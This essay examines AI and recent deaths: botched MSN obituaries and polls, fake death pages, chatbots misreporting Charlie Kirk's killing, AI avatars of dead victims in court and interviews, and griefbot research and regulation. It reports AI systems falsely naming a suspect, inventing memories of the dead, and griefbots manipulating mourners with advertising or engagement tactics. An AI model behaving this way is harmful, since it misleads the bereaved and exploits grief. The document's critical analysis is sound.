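Brandon Hunter, a father of three who had played basketball for the Boston Celtics and the Orlando Magic, collapsed and died in September 2023, aged 42. Microsoft's news portal, MSN, then carried an obituary headlined "Brandon Hunter useless at 42". Windows Central's *Microsoft News (MSN) published a garbled AI-generated article* traced the obituary to the publisher Race Track, which credited it only to "Editor". The obituary described Hunter as having "performed in 67 video games" and, in a passage that The Daily Beast quotes, as having once managed "17 factors" against Milwaukee. MSN deleted it after fans noticed.

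A program cruder than a language model may have written this obituary, although people often cite it as a warning about language models. The mistakes look like bad synonyms, with "games" turned into "video games", "points" into "factors" and, presumably, "dead" into "useless". Much of the text also seemed to come from a TMZ Sports obituary, so somebody may have run that article through software that swaps words to hide copying. Scientific American's *Don’t Blame AI. Plagiarism Is Turning Digital News into Hot Garbage* partly blames such plagiarism mills.

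Search Engine Land's *Microsoft calls deceased NBA player ‘useless’ in AI-written obituary* points out that MSN had laid off two dozen editorial staff a few years before the obituary. It seems unlikely that anyone read the headline calling Hunter "useless" before it appeared. Current models don't write like this, but their mistakes are harder to notice, so careful editing matters more as their prose improves.

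Six weeks later, police found Lilie James, a 21-year-old water polo coach, dead at the Sydney school where she worked. A man she had recently stopped seeing had killed her. Microsoft's news service republished the Guardian's report of her death, and its software placed a poll beside it asking readers to guess whether the cause was murder, accident or suicide. Many readers assumed the Guardian had written the poll, and some wanted the paper to sack its reporter. The Guardian's chief executive complained to Microsoft's president. Microsoft took the poll down and switched off automated polls on all news articles.

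The poll contained no false statement, so an accuracy check would not have flagged it. It was wrong because it made a guessing game out of a young woman's death while her parents were in the first days of mourning. Even someone who thinks we owe nothing to the dead can object to that.

Other sites invent obituaries for advertising money. They look for names that people have suddenly started searching for and use software to write a page about each one. When Beth Mazur, an advocate for people with chronic illness, died in December 2023, several such pages announced that her friend Brian Vastag had died as well. Vastag, a former journalist, was alive, and told The Verge that at least four people had contacted mutual friends believing that he and Mazur had died together. In March 2024, Google widened its spam rules to cover pages mass-produced to manipulate search rankings, whether a person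 or a program writes them. The business continued, and *AI is fueling a surge in celebrity death hoaxes* (Smith, 2025) describes fake obituaries of celebrities, including one of Jackie Chan, who was also alive.

Errors after a violent death can be more dangerous than the outdated answers of assistants that still named Francis as Pope in 2025. In September 2025 a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a Utah university. CBS News reported that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, told users the next day that Kirk was alive. An account run by the search company Perplexity described the shooting as hypothetical. The worst error was in Google's AI summary, which for a time identified the student who had asked Kirk his last question as the person the FBI was looking for. This could have got the student attacked. By the next morning the claim no longer appeared in Google's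 summary, and Perplexity had deleted its post.

### Which press rules can a model follow?

Most British newspapers belong to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) and have agreed to follow its Editors' Code. They must approach bereaved people with sympathy and discretion, and handle publication sensitively. Under IPSO's guidance, papers may report a death against the family's wishes, but should not be the ones to break the news to close relatives. Reports of a suicide must leave out excessive detail about the method, in case readers copy it. In the United States, the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ) has a voluntary code under which reporters should balance the public's need for information against the harm that reporting may do. They should also not pander to lurid curiosity, and the poll about Lilie James plainly did.

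The rule on suicide carries over most easily, because following it doesn't require contacting anyone. But it is harder for a chatbot to follow than for a newspaper, which can leave the method out once. A chatbot's users can ask for the method repeatedly, and the details may be in the search results the model is summarising. The rule matters because coverage may contribute to further deaths. David Fink and colleagues estimated that in the five months after Robin Williams died in 2014, about 1,800 more Americans killed themselves than past trends predicted, though they could not show how many had been influenced by the coverage.

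Journalists' rules on naming the dead need some adapting for AI. A model can't ask the police whether the relatives know, as a reporter can, but it can check whether the family, the police or an employer has released the name. The main danger is that the model works out the name from other sources. Suppose a ferry company says only that an engineer has died. A reader asks a chatbot who it was, and it finds an old crew list and a matching profile on a careers site. If the chatbot names the right person, his mother may learn of his death from a screenshot of the answer. If the listed engineer had swapped shifts with a colleague, his family could see a false report of his death. The chatbot should say that nobody has released the name, even if strangers on social media are guessing.

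The rule about approaching families is relevant to a model even though the model can't contact them. A reporter's phone call intrudes on a family but also protects it. The engineer's wife can correct his age, ask the paper to leave out the name of his daughter's school, and prepare for the article. If the editor uses AI to avoid making the call, the wife suffers less intrusion but probably more errors. The model can leave a gap where it lacks a fact and mark the sentences that only she or the investigators could confirm. It can also flag when two news reports repeat the same unnamed source, which editors in a hurry may miss.

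AI drafting is much safer when the person who asks for the draft knows the facts. Writing for Poynter, an obituary writer at the Tampa Bay Times saw a use for it in the obituaries that families write themselves, often while dazed by grief. Marketplace's *When ChatGPT writes your obituary* (2026) describes how Donna Guthrie asked ChatGPT to write her own obituary shortly after she turned 80 and lost her brother. She can delete a hobby it invents for her, but the ferry engineer can't correct a draft, so the editor has to find someone who can.

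IPSO also requires newspapers to correct significant errors promptly and prominently, but this rule is hard to apply to AI systems. When Google's false summary disappeared, people who had already read it got no correction. A chatbot company that stores conversations could in principle tell users that an answer about a death was wrong. At a minimum, relatives should have a quick way to report an error and stop the system from repeating it.

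Models should still discuss recent deaths. A refusal sends readers elsewhere, perhaps to the pages that falsely reported Brian Vastag's death. If someone asks about the ferry, it is better to answer that the police have named the engineer and that investigators don't yet know what caused the fire.

### Words the dead never said

In October 2024 OFF Radio Kraków, a Polish public station that had just parted with about a dozen journalists, broadcast an "interview" with the poet Wisława Szymborska, who died in 2012, about that month's Nobel Prize in Literature. Both voices were synthetic. Michał Rusinek, her former secretary and the head of her foundation, had let the station use her name, saying that she had a sense of humour and would have found it funny. More than 20,000 people signed a petition against replacing journalists with AI, and the station ended its experiment after about a week.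 Although Szymborska had not died recently, the case shows how little an AI interview can offer. Listeners could not learn from it what she thought of the prizewinner, because she died before the prize was awarded and had no opinion about it.

Jim Acosta published an interview with an avatar of Joaquin Oliver, one of the students murdered at Parkland, on 4 August 2025, which would have been Joaquin's 25th birthday. Acosta had left CNN that January, and the interview appeared on his own online show, not on national television as Spitale and Germani write. The avatar drew on things Joaquin had written and posted. When Acosta asked what had happened to Joaquin, it thanked him for his curiosity, talked about gun violence and a safer future, and recommended stronger gun laws, mental health support and community engagement. The answer sounds more like a press release than like something a 17-year-old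 would say. Critics asked why Acosta had not interviewed one of the students who survived. Joaquin's father answered that people should be angry about the shooting, not about the AI.

The video of Christopher Pelkey, which his sister Stacey Wales scripted, had the most serious consequences. The family played it in May 2025, just before Judge Todd Lang sentenced Gabriel Horcasitas for manslaughter. The defence had no notice that the family would use AI, according to KVIA, but did not object at the hearing. Lang told the family "I loved that AI" and called the message genuine. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven. Lang imposed ten and a half, the most the law allowed in this case.

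Wales told a Harvard audience, O'Grady reports, that she gave the avatar no view about the length of the sentence because she did not know what her brother's would have been. But the judge treated this omission as evidence. "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence," he said, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Arizona Appeals Court Vacates Sentence Because Judge Relied on AI Video* (2026). He also spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" of Horcasitas, though Wales says she deliberately left forgiveness out. Pereira (2025), in *Murder victim 'speaks' beyond the grave in AI generated video at sentencing*, reported that the avatar "sought forgiveness". The judge and Pereira therefore disagreed about whether Pelkey was granting forgiveness or asking for it, when he had done neither.

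On 30 September 2026, three appeal judges threw out the sentence but upheld the conviction. Because the defence had not objected to the video, Horcasitas had to show fundamental error, a mistake serious enough for an appeals court to correct anyway. The state argued that the video was reliable because Wales was close to her brother, believed he would have said these things, and had written a script consistent with one of his own statements. The judges replied that the video showed his thoughts as his sister imagined them. They compared it with photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his grave, which Arizona's highest court had allowed in an earlier case but considered close to the limit of what was acceptable. Unlike the video, those photographs recorded something that had happened. The judges could not tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but had no doubt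 that it "played a role".

The court was protecting Horcasitas, who was alive and facing prison, so its ruling does not depend on whether anyone can wrong Christopher Pelkey now that he is dead. Taylor, who thinks nobody can, could still agree with all of it.

### The case for invented speech

Wales feared that the judge would know her brother only from autopsy photographs and footage of the shooting. Courts hear from the killer but never from the person killed, and a victim statement is meant to reduce that imbalance. Wales told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she wanted to sway the judge and that nobody leaves a film complaining that it was too emotional. She also compared her video to early photographs, which courts took years to accept.

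She is right that emotion belongs at a sentencing hearing, since a judge who felt nothing about Pelkey's death would have missed something important. But the family had other ways to convey it. Martinson (2025), in *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*, counted ten people who spoke for him and nearly fifty who wrote, and a slideshow of family pictures played during the speeches. The appeal judges also allowed the real footage of Pelkey that Wales had put into her video, and his brother had read out something Pelkey had written. The comparison with photography fails because a photograph, unless someone has tampered with it, records what was in front of the camera, while the AI video recorded only what Wales thought Pelkey would say.

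The Olivers used the avatar to make people listen. In 2024 they and other bereaved parents had lent AI versions of their children's voices to a campaign that called members of Congress about gun control. Speaking for the dead in a public cause has a long tradition. In John McCrae's 1915 poem "In Flanders Fields", dead soldiers urge the living to carry on their fight, and nobody accuses McCrae of forging testimony. It is hard to see why parents may not speak for a son they brought up if a poet may speak for thousands of soldiers he never met.

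The difference lies in what the audience expects. Readers of a poem know that a poet chose every word, and a member of Congress who gets a campaign call knows that campaigners wrote the message. Interviews and victim statements are supposed to contain a person's own words, so people give them extra weight, and invented speech presented in these forms gets the same weight. Acosta could ask follow-up questions but could not learn anything about Joaquin from the answers, and a viewer who opposed gun control would have had to argue with the likeness of a murdered boy. His parents could have made the same case in their own names, and people could then have questioned them.

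The public's right to know doesn't support any of these three uses, because the public learned nothing about the dead from them. It does support reporting what a dead person really said, including things the family would rather keep quiet. If investigators recover a message in which the engineer complained about a faulty valve, the site should publish it. A fabricated message from a model, however plausible, makes a real one found later harder to believe.

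### Does a label help?

Pelkey's avatar began by saying that it was a version of him recreated with AI. On appeal, the state and the victims also argued that the video was clearly credited to his sister, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). Everyone in the courtroom therefore knew that Pelkey was not really speaking, but an experienced judge still responded as if he had heard from Pelkey. The appeal judges wrote that "No disclaimer could cure that error", partly because the avatar went on to claim that it was a true representation of him. In their view, the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed and what Pelkey himself thought.

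A label can tell people that software made the picture without making them feel that someone else wrote the words. If Wales says, "My brother would have said that he believes in forgiveness," listeners will wonder how she knows, but they don't think to ask when a video shows him saying it. Wales has told Gault that if she has to, she will read the same script aloud at the new hearing, before the same judge. Hearing her read it would make it clearer than any caption that the words are hers.

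Labels help even less when relatives, like Denise Fergus, object to seeing the image at all. Within two days of the singer Dolly Parton's death on 25 August 2026, fabricated pictures of her in a hospital gown, with tubes taped to her face, appeared on YouTube videos. SmarterArticles' *Dolly Parton and the Tribute Flood* (2026), citing Mashable, notes that most of these videos carried YouTube's notice about AI-made content, and that YouTube featured some of them on its own promotional pages. Euronews' *Dolly Parton's sister criticises 'AI and endless garbage'* (2026) reports that Parton's sister Stella complained about what people were posting.

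Still, labels are worth having. They probably prevent the plainest deception, in which a viewer believes that Parton really lay in that bed, and they help later writers avoid treating a fake as a record. The SPJ has long asked journalists, in its code, to label re-enactments. But an actor in a television re-enactment usually looks a little wrong, which reminds viewers that they are watching an actor. A good synthetic likeness removes that reminder, so viewers have to rely on the caption alone.

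### Does the family's approval help?

In all three cases, someone close to the dead person had agreed. Their approval addresses Stella Parton's complaint that a stranger is exploiting a family's loss. It doesn't address the complaint about false attribution, because words invented for a dead man aren't his own, whether his sister or a journalist invents them.

A family's approval is weak evidence even about what the dead person would have said. Kathleen Coleman, a Harvard classicist who spoke at the same event as Wales, observed that "Nobody is ever completely predictable." Relatives may also have a stake in what the statement says. Wales wanted the maximum sentence, and although she kept that out of the script, few courts would let one interested party write another witness's testimony. The family also cannot consent on behalf of other people affected by the statement. Horcasitas had no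 say in the video, even though his liberty depended partly on it.

Spitale and Germani mention a stricter rule that would let avatars use only words the person recorded. This fits the Arizona decision well. An editor could still cut a recording until a refusal sounds like agreement, but anyone can compare the clip with the original. The rule would also let people prepare their own statements. If Pelkey had been dying slowly and had approved a script for his killer's sentencing, the main objection to the video would not have applied, though the defence could still have complained that a lifelike avatar was more moving than a signed statement.

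Nobody should put invented first-person speech by a recently dead person into a news report, an interview or a court hearing unless that person approved the words, even if the speech is labelled and the family agrees. The case for a ban is much weaker elsewhere. Parents should be able to make a campaign film in which their dead son speaks, as long as it is obviously their film. The hardest cases will be campaign clips that circulate without their context and start to look like news, and it is not clear that any rule about the original film can prevent that.

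The editor can publish a feature under these limits if it leaves out what he couldn't confirm, gives the cause of the fire as unknown, and quotes only things the engineer said or wrote. The limits rule out the video of the engineer thanking his crewmates, even if his wife agrees to it. The chatbot is worse, because readers would ask it how the fire started and it would answer as the one man who might have known, while the investigators are still trying to find out. The site could instead let readers ask the same questions of a tool that answers in the site's own name and links to what the investigators have published.

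## Do griefbots wrong the dead or harm the people who use them?

The editor's chatbot would have answered strangers in the ferry engineer's name. His mother wants a private one. A few weeks after the funeral, she pastes years of his text messages into an ordinary chatbot and asks it to reply as he would. She publishes nothing, and she knows that he is dead. Most objections to inventing speech for the dead concern an audience that might believe the dead person really said it, but here the mother is the only audience, and she asked for the replies. The remaining questions are whether the griefbot harms her and whether she wrongs her son by making it.

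### Ten years of griefbots

Eugenia Kuyda presented the chatbot she made of Roman Mazurenko in 2016 as a way to accept his death. Spitale and Germani quote her as saying it was "not about pretending someone's alive". The code reportedly became the basis of Replika, an app whose users treat its chatbots as friends or partners. Around the same time, the journalist James Vlahos built a "Dadbot" to preserve his dying father's stories, and it later grew into the service HereAfter AI. Project December, the site where Joshua Barbeau talked with a simulation of his fiancée, lost access to GPT-3 but now has its own models and still offers to simulate the dead for a small fee.

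Marketplace's *Talking with AI ghosts of loved ones* (2026) describes a growing market for griefbots. In China, one engineer said he had helped more than 600 families "achieve reunion" with their dead for the Tomb-Sweeping Festival. Microsoft and Meta hold patents on ways to simulate people who have died, though Meta says it has no plans to use its own.

Many mourners use a cheaper companion app instead of a specialist griefbot service. *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?* describes a user called Anthony who made a "memorial companion" of his cousin this way. "I'm just talking to a character," he said. His family disliked the idea at first but later became more accepting.

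### What the builder decides

Morris and Brubaker set out the design choices for griefbots, including whether the bot speaks as the dead person, which they call reincarnation, or about them, which they call representation. A reincarnation of a woman called Jenny might generate "I love tulips", whereas a representation would describe the tulip as Jenny's favourite flower.

Another choice is whether the griefbot stays as the person was or changes over time. If it stays fixed, the engineer's mother can ask about his childhood, but it should be unable to answer questions about next year's election. If it changes, it will take in her news and generate his supposed opinions about events he did not live to see, and the longer she uses it, the less of its output will relate to him.

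Builders decide whether a griefbot can start a conversation. A mother might welcome a birthday message from a griefbot of her dead son, or the message might upset her just after she has got through a morning without crying.

Companies differ most over how the relationship should end. Seance AI intended its griefbot for short-term use, to give a sense of closure, according to Undark (2024), while You, Only Virtual promised that customers would "never have to say goodbye". A company that charges every month, rather than once for a farewell, has a financial reason to prolong the relationship, because it loses money when a customer recovers and cancels.

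King's College London's *Can you really talk to the dead using AI?* describes researchers who tried several services and found that the more they personalised a griefbot, the more artificial it felt. One griefbot repeated their own phrases back to them. When the conversation turned to the death, another sent a message full of emojis suggesting they chat about "something a bit cheerier".

### What users report

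Manning and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder compared reincarnation with representation. Each of their 16 participants, aged 22 to 50, spent about 20 minutes with each version, in random order, and then gave an interview. Replies took a minute or more. *Artificial resurrection* (Metzger, 2026) reports that the team had expected people to find the experience creepy, like the television series *Black Mirror*. Most participants instead found it moving.

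They generally preferred the version that spoke in the first person. One woman said it gave her "the closure I needed so bad". Another thanked the griefbot for keeping her grandmother's promise to visit her after death. But a third found the first-person version "almost too real" and chose the other because it felt less like impersonation.

Participants forgave wrong or vague facts more easily than words the dead person would not have used. A man whose griefbot had his stepfather's background right lost interest when it greeted him in a way his stepfather never would have. A woman accepted "mija" from her simulated grandmother but noticed that her real grandmother had not used the other Spanish endearments. In one case the third-person version happened to be more lifelike because the participant's grandmother had always talked at people instead of with them.

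In this study, having the griefbot speak about the dead person rather than as them often didn't keep users at a safe distance. Several people began calling the third-person version "grandma" or "grandpa" right after it introduced itself as someone speaking about their grandparent. Nobody mistook the first-person version for someone speaking about the grandparent.

Li and Lan, at Fudan University in Shanghai, interviewed 26 people who had used griefbots for much longer, all for at least a month and two for two years. Many valued having somewhere private to grieve. When one woman tried talking to a friend about her grandfather, the friend told her to move forward. Another woman felt guilty for having thought that death might be better for her grandmother, who was suffering at the time. Talking to the griefbot felt like being forgiven. "I know it is not real," she said, but it made her feel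 better.

Li and Lan's participants worked hard to maintain their griefbots' likeness to the dead. One corrected hers with "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." Another attributed his griefbot's memory lapses to his uncle's age. But mistakes could also remind people that they were using software and prompt them to pull back. A young man who had made a chatbot of a friend feared he would come to treat it as that friend and get hurt again.

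### What small interview studies cannot show

These studies show that griefbots comfort some people, but not how often, because both recruited people who were open to the idea. Li and Lan found their participants on social media sites where users discuss digital mourning, and anyone who had tried a griefbot for one night and hated it would not have qualified. Most people may be less keen. *AI ghosts are a ‘tool of our age.’* (Beauchemin, 2026) reports a survey in which most Canadians said they would not turn to a griefbot after losing a partner.

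The studies also offer little evidence about the worst losses. Ten of the 16 people in the Colorado study talked to a simulated grandparent, as did half of those in the Chinese study. No participant in either study had lost a child, and only one had lost a partner, a boyfriend. Only two of the deaths in the Colorado study had happened within the past year. The engineer's mother, a few weeks after her son's funeral, is in a very different position from a man of 32 whose grandfather died more than twenty years ago.

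Individual stories also need some caution. Manning and colleagues describe the relative of the woman who found closure as her grandmother in one place, her mother in another and her sister in a third. The press coverage adds no further evidence, because Metzger, Marketplace and Hulick's Science News report, *AI 'ghosts' can comfort mourners* (2026), all cover the same 16 people.

Neither study measured grief on a clinical scale. Under the American criteria, psychiatrists diagnose prolonged grief disorder in adults when intense longing for the dead person, or preoccupation with them, still disrupts their lives at least a year after the death. Scoring these symptoms before and after someone uses a griefbot would not show whether the griefbot made a difference. Most people's grief eases without treatment, so a mourner who feels better after six months with a griefbot might have improved anyway.

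Researchers could deal with this by running a controlled trial that randomly assigns some mourners to a griefbot and others to something comparable, such as writing letters to the dead person. They would need to follow the mourners for months and check what happens when the griefbot is taken away. Li and Lan call for clinical research, and Spitale and Germani describe the existing evidence as scarce. Until there is more, companies that advertise healing and critics who predict lasting damage both lack good grounds for confidence.

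Nora Freya Lindemann has argued that companies should have to prove griefbots safe and effective before people use them widely, as with an experimental therapeutic device. This is a reasonable demand of a company that sells a griefbot as a treatment for grief. It would be harder to apply to a general chatbot that a mourner has asked to talk like her son. Two researchers interviewed by Scientific American suggest, more modestly, that patients talk to a griefbot and then discuss what came up with a human therapist.

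### Continuing bonds and letting go

For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists followed Freud in thinking that mourners recover by gradually detaching themselves from the dead. In their 1996 book *Continuing Bonds*, Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman argued instead that people normally keep up a relationship with the dead, and that this can help them cope. Spitale and Germani cite research by Craig Klugman in which nearly 96% of people continued such bonds, for example through dreams or by talking at a graveside.

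If that is normal, talking to a griefbot may be normal too. A widow who tells her husband's photograph about her day knows he is dead, and as far as anyone can tell, the people in these studies also knew their loved ones were dead. Some cultures expect continuing contact with ancestors, so a habit that looks like denial in one family may be an ordinary duty in another.

Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT, thinks simulations of dead partners make it hard for the bereaved to "let go". MIT News quotes her calling them "something we are inflicting on ourselves because it's such a seductive technology". There is a good argument for this worry that doesn't depend on mourners giving up their bonds with the dead. When a widow talks to a photograph, she has to supply her husband's replies from memory. Over time she learns to carry him with her, and she also notices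 that he does not answer. A griefbot supplies the replies for her, so she may never have to do that work, and she no longer experiences the silence from which she would have learned that he was gone.

The Chinese interviews give this argument mixed support. Users took an active part, correcting the griefbots and imagining whatever was missing. One griefbot referred to its own limits, telling a woman that it could hug her only "in emptiness", which moved her to tell her grandmother she was sorry. But a man who shared new photographs of his village felt as though his grandfather "were still alive". That feeling may be a passing comfort or the start of avoiding the truth, and it is hard to tell which from an interview.

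How long someone uses a griefbot is a poor test of harm, because people visit graves for decades without anyone worrying. Li and Lan suggest better warning signs, such as difficulty stopping, emotional dependence on the system and persistent avoidance of anything that confirms the death. There is little cause for alarm if the engineer's mother talks to the griefbot on Sunday evenings and sees her friends during the week, but Turkle's worry applies if she stops answering her husband because the griefbot is easier company.

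People in the Colorado study tended to worry more about others becoming dependent on griefbots than about becoming dependent themselves. One woman's brother was still asking months later how their grandmother could have done this to him. She thought he might become addicted to questioning a griefbot because "no answer would ever be enough". She may well have been right, but most people find it easier to imagine addiction in others than in themselves, so the participants' confidence about their own use is not very reassuring.

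### Memories that nobody had

If the simulated grandmother's story about the scarf was invented, the woman who read it might still come to remember it as real. Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, calls this mnemonic distortion and defines it as a harm to a person's knowledge in "Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion", published in *Philosophy & Technology* in November 2026. A griefbot generates something false about the dead person, and the user absorbs it. The invented material then partly shapes her idea of that person and, at worst, replaces her real memories.

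*The Dead Did Not Say That* (SmarterArticles, 2026) explains the mechanism, which Ward calls boundary conflation. Some of a griefbot's replies repeat what the dead person wrote, some extrapolate from it, and some are invented, but all are in the same style and seem to come from the same speaker. Ward compares this to reading a biography of an author you know well. You trust the unfamiliar parts because the familiar ones are right, and nothing on the page shows that the biographer invented some of them.

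Ward accepts that memory is unreliable even without griefbots. A brother's version of a family holiday can change his sister's memory of it, and so can imagining what a dead parent would have said. But the sister can argue with her brother, and someone who imagines a reply knows they made it up. The griefbot user didn't make up the scarf story and had nobody left to ask about it. Ward adds that people tend to overestimate the accuracy of language models and to trust a source more when it responds to them, and that grief can cloud their judgement.

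Some users say they want only a feeling of closeness, not information. Ward doesn't think this protects them, because a griefbot generates new content regardless of what they want from it. A man who asks his simulated father about the day's news forms a belief about what his father would have thought.

*Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* (Hedrih, 2026) lends the idea some support. It reports an experiment in which people formed more false memories and remembered less of what was true when a chatbot slipped slight misinformation into its conversations. But the researchers had set up the chatbot to mislead people, and the memories were not about dead relatives. The scarf story is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the woman noticed the problem and asked about it. It would be more worrying if someone believed such a story and repeated it to her family, but she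 would be unlikely to mention it to an interviewer.

Users also change their memories on purpose. One woman in the Chinese study said she would gradually forget her father's stubbornness and sternness, because she didn't want him "to become like that". Mourners have always done this, and a griefbot that sounds like a gentler version of the dead person probably makes it easier. This may be good for the woman, but it is less good for her father if he would have wanted his family to remember him as he was.

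Ward thinks the risk depends on design. For instance, a griefbot could show the original message behind a reply and mark everything else as a guess. That would help the engineer's mother tell her son's words from the software's, but it would also keep interrupting the feeling of talking to him. The Colorado participants cared more about that feeling than about facts, so many users would probably switch the marks off.

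### Does a griefbot wrong the data donor?

Inventing a dead person's words in private does not in itself wrong them. When a daughter imagines what her late mother would have said about a new job, nobody thinks she needs permission. The engineer's mother would not wrong her son either if she wrote his replies herself in a notebook. So if a griefbot wrongs the data donor, the wrong must lie in something that software or a company adds.

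Spitale and Germani think the dead person's consent is essential. They point out that someone might be happy for relatives to read his diary after his death but not for an AI system to generate new statements from it in his name. That is a strong reason to keep his diary out of a griefbot, but a weaker reason to keep out the texts he sent his mother, because he chose to tell her those things and she is free to reread them. Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, who study the ethics of AI at Cambridge, also want consent from the person whose data is used, though Spitale and Germani report that they think permission from the next of kin could be enough.

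Most of the recently dead gave no consent. Most participants in Masaki Iwasaki's experiment did not want anyone to recreate them, but they were not thinking of a mother's private chatbot. When someone left no instructions, it seems reasonable to let a close relative make a private griefbot from what the dead person shared with that relative. It may really help the relative, and any harm to the dead person is small. If the person refused, the refusal should stand, for the same reasons it should stand when a grieving relative wants a video.

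Secrets are a more serious problem. Suppose the engineer's wife gives a griefbot his whole email account and asks whether he was ever unhappy with her. It may draw on what he told an old friend in confidence, or it may invent an affair. She can't tell which has happened, so she might dismiss a real secret as a software error or lose her good opinion of him over something the software made up. The griefbot could also violate the privacy of the friend, who is still alive. These risks are a practical reason to include only what the dead person sent to the user, whatever one thinks about the moral status of digital remains.

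What a user makes a griefbot say can be objectionable even if nobody else reads it. Spitale and Germani cite warnings that people could use griefbots to act out fantasies or to degrade the dead. Suppose a man whose wife left him shortly before she died makes a griefbot of her apologise every night and beg to come back. James Stacey Taylor, who holds that nothing after a death can wrong the person who died, would have to say that the man wrongs nobody, though Taylor might pity him. Barbara Baum Levenbook, who thinks degradation is bad for people even when they cannot know of it, could say that he degrades his wife. Levenbook's view seems closer to the truth, because the natural objection to what he is doing is about her.

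The case of the woman who felt forgiven is less troubling. If the griefbot helped her stop blaming herself, it took nothing from her grandmother. Only her grandmother could decide to forgive her, and the woman would have been taking that decision for granted if she had believed the forgiveness was real, but by her own account she did not.

### Three imaginary services

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska invented three companies to show how griefbots might go wrong even when the technology works. In the first scenario, according to the University of Cambridge's summary, a woman uses a service called MaNana to simulate her grandmother, who never agreed to it. She enjoys it until the free premium trial ends and the advertisements begin. One evening, while she is cooking her grandmother's carbonara, the griefbot tells her to order a delivery instead. She feels that she has disrespected her grandmother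 and wants to say goodbye properly, but the company lets her delete her account and not the griefbot.

Advertising is the clearest wrong in the scenario. The suggestion influences the user only because it comes in the voice of a woman they loved and trusted, and the company is selling that trust. Charging for a subscription is less offensive, since people also pay for headstones. But Klugman imagines a company that makes a griefbot without asking anyone and then offers it to the family for a monthly fee, like an amusement park selling visitors a photograph of themselves on a ride. A family that would never have ordered a griefbot might find it very hard to refuse one that had already been made.

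The second company, Paren't, serves children. A dying mother leaves a griefbot for her eight-year-old son. It helps him at first, but as it adapts to him it generates confusing replies, including some that suggest he will soon meet her in person. Young children often struggle to understand that death is permanent, and a griefbot that answers as his mother every night makes this harder. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would restrict such services to adults. That seems right for anything that generates new speech. A mother who wants to leave her son something can record stories and birthday messages, which can't generate new replies that confuse him.

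In the third scenario, an old man secretly buys a twenty-year subscription to a service called Stay, hoping to comfort his adult children after his death. One of them wants nothing to do with it but receives a stream of emails in their father's voice. The other talks to the griefbot, finds it exhausting, and feels guilty about wanting to switch it off. They can't cancel the subscription because the contract was their father's.

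The father in this story consented to everything, so the people wronged are his children. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska therefore argue for mutual consent, which requires agreement from both the person a griefbot imitates and the people who will talk to it. The case is even stronger when the dead person was cruel. A woman whose father beat her should never open her email and find a message from a bot imitating him. Spitale and Germani note that relatives can also pressure each other by asking why someone never talks to Dad's bot and whether they miss him at all.

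A griefbot can also shut down before its user is ready to lose it. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, some users held online funerals for chatbots that weren't based on real people. A mother who had talked to her dead son's griefbot for a year could feel that she was losing him again if the company ran out of money and shut it down. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska want companies to plan how to retire griefbots considerately. Advance notice and a copy of the conversations would help, but she still wouldn't be able to talk to the griefbot.

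### Safeguards and their costs

In *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, Spitale and Germani combine ideas like these into a demanding standard. The dead person should have authorised the griefbot in life, and every user should opt in. Its makers should use only data that the person provided for this purpose, and should make it unmistakable that the griefbot is a simulation. It should serve remembrance or grief support, mostly in private, which would exclude uses like the video of Christopher Pelkey shown in court. Heirs, not the company, should control it and be able to shut it down for good. It should not simulate new memories or develop beyond limits the dead person set.

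If companies met this standard, few griefbots would wrong anyone, but very few would exist, because almost none of the people whom mourners now simulate gave permission while alive. The rule would exclude most users in both studies. It could also push mourners towards general chatbots, where nobody checks for consent.

Spitale and Germani want to limit new content so that a griefbot preserves the dead person and does not reinvent them, but a system that converses freely has to produce sentences the person never said. Taken strictly, their rule permits only an archive that plays back recordings. That may be the safest product, and the King's College London researchers found archival tools calmer to use. But an archive would not have helped the woman who felt guilty about her grandmother, because her grandmother had never recorded an answer to what the woman needed to tell her.

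Giving control to the heirs works badly when they disagree. If the engineer's wife inherits control, she could delete the griefbot his mother talks to every Sunday. She should be able to stop anyone from showing it to other people and to have her own messages removed from it. But it is much less clear that she should be able to stop his mother from privately using messages her son sent her.

Few people oppose disclosure, but it does less than one might expect. Everyone in the Colorado study knew what they were talking to, and some still called a narrator "grandpa." A reminder protects people from being deceived, which was rarely the problem, but does not stop them from becoming attached.

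Some safeguards take very little away from mourners, and nothing that users said they valued. Companies can keep advertising out of griefbots, never let one make the first contact, let users leave without hearing a plea to stay in the dead person's voice, and honour refusals they know about. They have no good reason to wait for clinical trials before adopting these measures.

### China's rules since July 2026

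China has already made some of these safeguards compulsory. In April 2026, five government departments issued rules on "human-like interaction services", which took effect on 15 July. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the rules cover services offered to the public in China that simulate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. The law firm's summary does not mention the dead, but a commercial griefbot closely fits that description. It is less clear whether the rules cover a general assistant such as Doubao, because they exclude services like work assistants and question answering when they involve no continuing emotional interaction.

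The strictest rule bars anyone from providing a virtual family member or partner to people under 18, even if a parent agrees. A company could not lawfully offer Paren't in China, and a 16-year-old could not use a griefbot of her dead mother. The rule is a sensible precaution for an eight-year-old but may be too strict for the 16-year-old, since a few supervised sessions with a therapist would carry much less risk than unlimited use alone at night.

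For adults, the rules address dependence. Providers may not design a service to replace real social contact, or cater to users so much that it damages their relationships. They must tell people that they are not talking to a human. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must repeat this in pop-up reminders, and show how long the user has been on the service after every two hours without a break. Users must have an easy way to leave, and the service must not keep talking to make them stay. A promise that customers will never have to say goodbye would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

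The rules also require a provider to step in when a user seems at risk of suicide and to notify a guardian or emergency contact. This matters especially for griefbots. If a widow types that she wants to be with her husband, a system that stays in character might generate a loving reply that she takes as an invitation to join him.

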